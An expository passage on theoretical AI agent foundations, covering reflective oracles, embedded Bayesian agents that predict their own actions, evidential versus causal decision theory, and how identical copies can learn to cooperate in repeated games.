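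Some programs run forever without output. The oracle may assign their missing probability to 0 or 1, so every program's output probabilities add up to one.

The solution then takes three steps:

1. A program can find another program's probabilities by asking the oracle about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, halving the range each time.
2. It can therefore calculate the predictions of a Bayesian mixture of *all* programs that use the oracle. The mixture is then one of the environments it averages over.
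3. It can also choose the best action. Suppose pushing is worth $V_p$ and holding is worth $V_h$, both between 0 and 1. The agent considers a program that outputs 1 with probability $(V_p - V_h + 1)/2$ and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. It pushes if the answer is "yes" and holds if the answer is "no".

For example, if pushing is worth 0.6 and holding 0.4, the probability is 0.6 and the oracle must return "yes". It can answer at random only when the two actions are equally good, and then it doesn't matter which one the agent takes. The best policy is therefore a program with access to the oracle, so another agent of the same kind can include it among its hypotheses.

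Leike and colleagues also show how to approximate such an oracle. A search program builds a series of partial oracles. The $k$th covers only the first $k$ questions on a list and gives the probability of each "yes" as a multiple of $2^{-k}$. The search program can check in finite time whether a partial oracle obeys the rules so far, by running the programs those questions concern for $k$ steps. It then tries to extend the partial oracle and backtracks if no extension works. The answers eventually settle on those of a reflective oracle, but nobody can tell when they have. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the construction from binary symbols to larger alphabets, with separate symbol types for actions and observations.

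### Good predictions and bad policies

With the oracle, a group of agents can reach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Agents that have to learn one another's policies come close to a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game if they know the game and know that the others are Bayesian too.

Agents that don't know what game they are playing may never reach a Nash equilibrium. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 wins a round if the coins match, and agent 2 wins if they differ. Suppose agent 1 repeats "heads, heads, tails" and agent 2 always shows heads. Agent 1 wins two thirds of the rounds, though it could win them all by always showing heads. Agent 2 could also win them all, by repeating "tails, tails, heads".

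Neither agent changes its policy if it starts with a dogmatic prior, under which it is almost certain that any change would mean never earning anything again. Both agents still learn to predict the game perfectly as it is actually played, so a grain of truth doesn't protect them from this mistake.

Agents that use Thompson sampling explore more and do better. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that in any computable environment, known or unknown, the probability that each agent's policy is nearly a best response approaches one. Even these agents generally don't learn what the others would do in situations that haven't arisen, so they may respond badly if one does.

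### Predicting one's own actions

So far each agent has predicted only its environment, but an agent can also predict its own actions. There are two ways to arrange this. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has separate sets of hypotheses about its policy and its environment. It learns about its policy only from its actions and about its environment only from its observations. Its convergence results assume that its true policy is among its hypotheses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* shows that reflective oracles make it possible to satisfy this assumption.

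The other arrangement uses hypotheses about the whole joint process, the "universes" of Meulemans and colleagues. Let $\lambda$ be a universe, $h$ the history, $a$ the next action, $o$ the next observation (including any reward) and $w(\lambda \mid h)$ the current weight of $\lambda$. The agent's overall forecast $\rho$ is

$$\rho(o \mid h a) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda \mid h a)\,\lambda(o \mid h a), \qquad w(\lambda \mid h a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}.$$

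In the second equation, when the agent considers an action, universes that predicted this action gain weight before any observation arrives. An ordinary Bayesian agent changes its weights only after an observation.

To plan, the agent needs an environment channel, so it uses its own forecasts $\rho(o \mid h a)$ as one. It then adopts the policy with the highest expected reward in that environment, which Meulemans and colleagues call an *embedded best response*.

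Joint AIXI, the version of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter tested in an environment that echoes its actions, follows the same rule. They point out that the rule is somewhat short-sighted. When joint AIXI forecasts the next observation, it considers the action it is about to take but not those it intends to take later. Joint AIXI also lacks a grain of truth, because its hypotheses do not cover its own choices.

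They also describe a variant that keeps the same hypotheses but evaluates them only by how well they predict observations. For any sequence of actions, this variant assigns the observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI or joint AIXI would assign them.

*Embedded universal predictive intelligence*, the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, supplies the missing grain of truth by letting universes query an oracle. This can be a reflective oracle or an alternative they construct, the *reflective universal inductor*. The inductor answers queries about one forecast, a weighted mixture of all universes that can query the inductor itself. Unlike a reflective oracle, it leaves out the missing probability of programs that never produce an output. However, all agents that use it must have the same prior, and they can make only a limited number of queries per action, so they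 can't plan infinitely far ahead.

### Two copies at the cart

Suppose the two robots at the cart now run identical programs. The program is deterministic and receives the same inputs in both robots. Robot 1 hasn't finished running it, and thinks it equally likely to end in "push" or "hold". Here are two models that robot 1 might use:

| | Both push | Only robot 1 pushes | Only robot 2 pushes | Both hold |
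|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots are independent | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Robots are copies | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

In both models, each robot pushes with probability 1/2. The models differ once robot 1 assumes that it will push itself. The probability that robot 2 pushes is then

$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/4} = \frac{1}{2} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 0} = 1.$$

This can change what robot 1 does. Suppose the reward is 1 if the cart moves, minus 0.6 if the robot pushes. In the independent model, pushing is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so robot 1 holds. In the joint model, pushing is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so it pushes. Robot 2 makes the same calculation, and the cart moves.

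The program causes both robots' pushes, so robot 1's push doesn't cause robot 2's. In the same way, if you read the headline in one copy of a newspaper, you know the headline in every other copy, but crossing it out in yours leaves the others unchanged. If an engineer forced robot 1's arm to push, this would be no evidence about the program, so the probability that robot 2 pushes would still be 1/2.

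A causal version of the planning rule treats every action as if the engineer had forced it. The agent does not change the weights of the universes when it considers an action, so "both push" and "both hold" each keep a weight of 1/2, and robot 1 expects robot 2 to push half the time.

The evidence also depends on what robot 1 doesn't know. If the program tossed a separate fair coin in each robot, and robot 1 knew this, robot 1 could infer nothing about robot 2 from its own push, although the programs would still be identical.

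An ordinary agent could get the same numbers from a false theory. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that gives weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies whatever it does. It behaves like the agent that believes in copies, but it thinks its action makes the other agent do the same. The two theories predict the same results for every action the agent chooses, but, like Alice's and Bob's theories of the lamps, they make different predictions about what happens when somebody interferes.

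### The causal decision theorist's objection

*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news to learn you had taken, while *causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best effects. At the cart, a causal decision theorist would also push if she were confident enough that the other robot would. In the prisoner's dilemma, she would defect whatever she expected the other player to do. Her choice has no effect on the other player's, and defecting earns her 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects.

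A critic of evidential reasoning may argue that it is foolish to choose an action because it would be good news. For example, people who see doctors are ill more often than people who don't, but cancelling an appointment does not make a person healthier.

The evidential decision theorist can reply that two of the four outcomes in the causal decision theorist's argument are impossible. Identical deterministic programs with the same inputs can't earn 3 and 0. They can earn only 2 each or 1 each, and 2 is better. The doctor case is different because a patient who already knows her symptoms learns nothing more about her health from deciding to make an appointment.

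The causal decision theorist can answer that she never claimed the other outcomes would happen. She judges an action by imagining it changed while everything it doesn't cause stays fixed, as the engineer does when he seizes the robot's arm. The two sides can agree on every probability in the table, so observing the robots' behaviour won't settle which comparison a rational agent should make. But they also agree that two copies who reason evidentially will earn twice as much as two who reason causally.

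Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential rule partly because it allows this sort of cooperation, and partly because current predictive models in machine learning estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The second reason is a good one for studying the rule, but a weak argument that the rule is rational.

### Noticing a resemblance

An agent will rarely be told that it has met its copy, but it may be able to infer this. Meulemans and colleagues work through a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent cares only about the current round. Each agent initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being an identical copy, and the remaining probability to the other's program being an independent draw from the same collection of deterministic programs. With the payoffs above, an agent cooperates when the probability it assigns to the other being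 a copy exceeds 1/2.

Suppose the agents really are copies and $\alpha = 0.2$. Both start by defecting. Let $m$ be the prior probability that a program drawn from the collection would have defected in every round so far. If the agents are copies, only one draw has to fit the record, which has probability $m$. If they are independent, two draws have to fit, which has probability $m^2$. The probability of a copy is therefore

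$$\frac{\alpha m}{\alpha m + (1-\alpha)m^2} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)m}.$$

With some invented values of $m$, this gives:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | $m$ | Probability of a copy | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

From the fourth round, both agents cooperate for ever. This result depends on the starting probability. Some programs always defect against a defector, so $m$ never falls to zero. If $m$ never falls below 0.15, the agents eventually cooperate only if $\alpha$ is greater than 0.15/1.15, or about 0.13. Otherwise, they defect for ever, even though they are copies and their records match perfectly.

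Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours a large $\alpha$. A universe with two copies of the same agent has a shorter description than one with two different agents, because it needs only one program and an instruction to reuse it, rather than two programs. They state that a prior based on program length *always* makes an agent's own policy informative about its environment.

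But this doesn't guarantee that $\alpha$ is large enough for cooperation. A universe with two copies of a long program is far more probable than one that pairs it with one particular long alternative, but there are many alternatives, and some are very short. Suppose the alternatives have a total weight of 1, and the instruction "use it again" takes two bits. The copy then has a weight of $2^{-2}$, so $\alpha = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2$, and the agents above learn to cooperate. If the instruction takes three bits, $\alpha$ is only about 0.11, and they never learn to cooperate.

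Recognising a resemblance can also improve predictions. Suppose an agent gives a universe eight times the prior weight it would give if it treated its policy and its environment as unrelated. The upper limit on the agent's total penalty for poor prediction in that universe is then three bits lower, though the actual penalty may not change. In universes where the agents are less alike than the prior suggests, the limit is higher. But averaged over all universes, weighted by the prior, taking resemblance into account never makes predictions worse.

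### Where such agents end up

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is an embedded best response given its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a grain of truth get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in a repeated game where every agent sees all the actions. The agents must also satisfy the grain of uncertainty, so that no history has probability zero.

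Each agent's forecasts then converge on the true joint process. Since all the agents see the same history, their forecasts also come to match one another. They may still disagree about what would happen if one of them did something unexpected.

If the agents all start with the same mixture of universes, they approach an *embedded equilibrium*, in which they also agree about what an unexpected action would imply. Mutual cooperation between two copies in a single prisoner's dilemma can be an embedded equilibrium, but it is never a Nash equilibrium. If the agents' beliefs about themselves are unrelated to their beliefs about one another, the theory gives the same results as the ordinary one.

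Two copies of an agent that always cooperate eventually become certain that they will cooperate. Calculating the expected result of defecting then requires dividing zero by zero, as in the choice between $5 and $10. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by approaching certainty in steps. Suppose both copies cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, one copy's defection implies that the other defects too, so cooperating is better.

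Suppose instead that both robots cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and that robot 1 defects while robot 2 cooperates with probability $\varepsilon$. If robot 1 defects, then robot 2 has cooperated, so robot 1 expects to earn 3 by defecting. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, both versions predict certain cooperation. If nobody ever defects, observation can't distinguish them, so the theorist has to specify how the agents are related.

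The results are weaker when agents see different things or don't know what earns rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in these cases any deterministic policies, however bad, form a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. As in the game with the coins, each agent may believe that changing its policy would be disastrous. The researchers suggest adapting Thompson sampling to these agents but leave this to future work.

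### How embedded these agents are

These agents still need unlimited computation or an oracle. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, but call its unlimited computation a serious limitation. For example, it is unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve its own program.

Meulemans and colleagues also consider agents that plan only one step ahead and use predictions of their own behaviour for later steps. Each choice such an agent makes already involves a step of planning, so as it learns to predict its own choices, it in effect looks further ahead. They prove that it approaches nearly optimal planning only under an extra condition, which fails for mixtures based on program length. An agent that gradually plans more steps ahead doesn't need this condition.

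The interface is also fixed in advance. A hypothesis can represent the agent's death in a limited way, by ending the sequence of actions and observations, but new sensors are as much of a problem as they are for AIXI.

An agent that calculates a full embedded best response also ignores its predictions of its own behaviour when it plans, and assumes it will keep choosing well. Even if it has learned that a certain mushroom makes it behave oddly, it doesn't consider this when deciding whether to eat another. The agent that plans one step ahead could account for the mushroom's effects, because it expects to behave as its model predicts. But the equilibrium results for both kinds of agent assume that every real action comes from the planning rule, so they don't apply in a world where a mushroom can change that rule.
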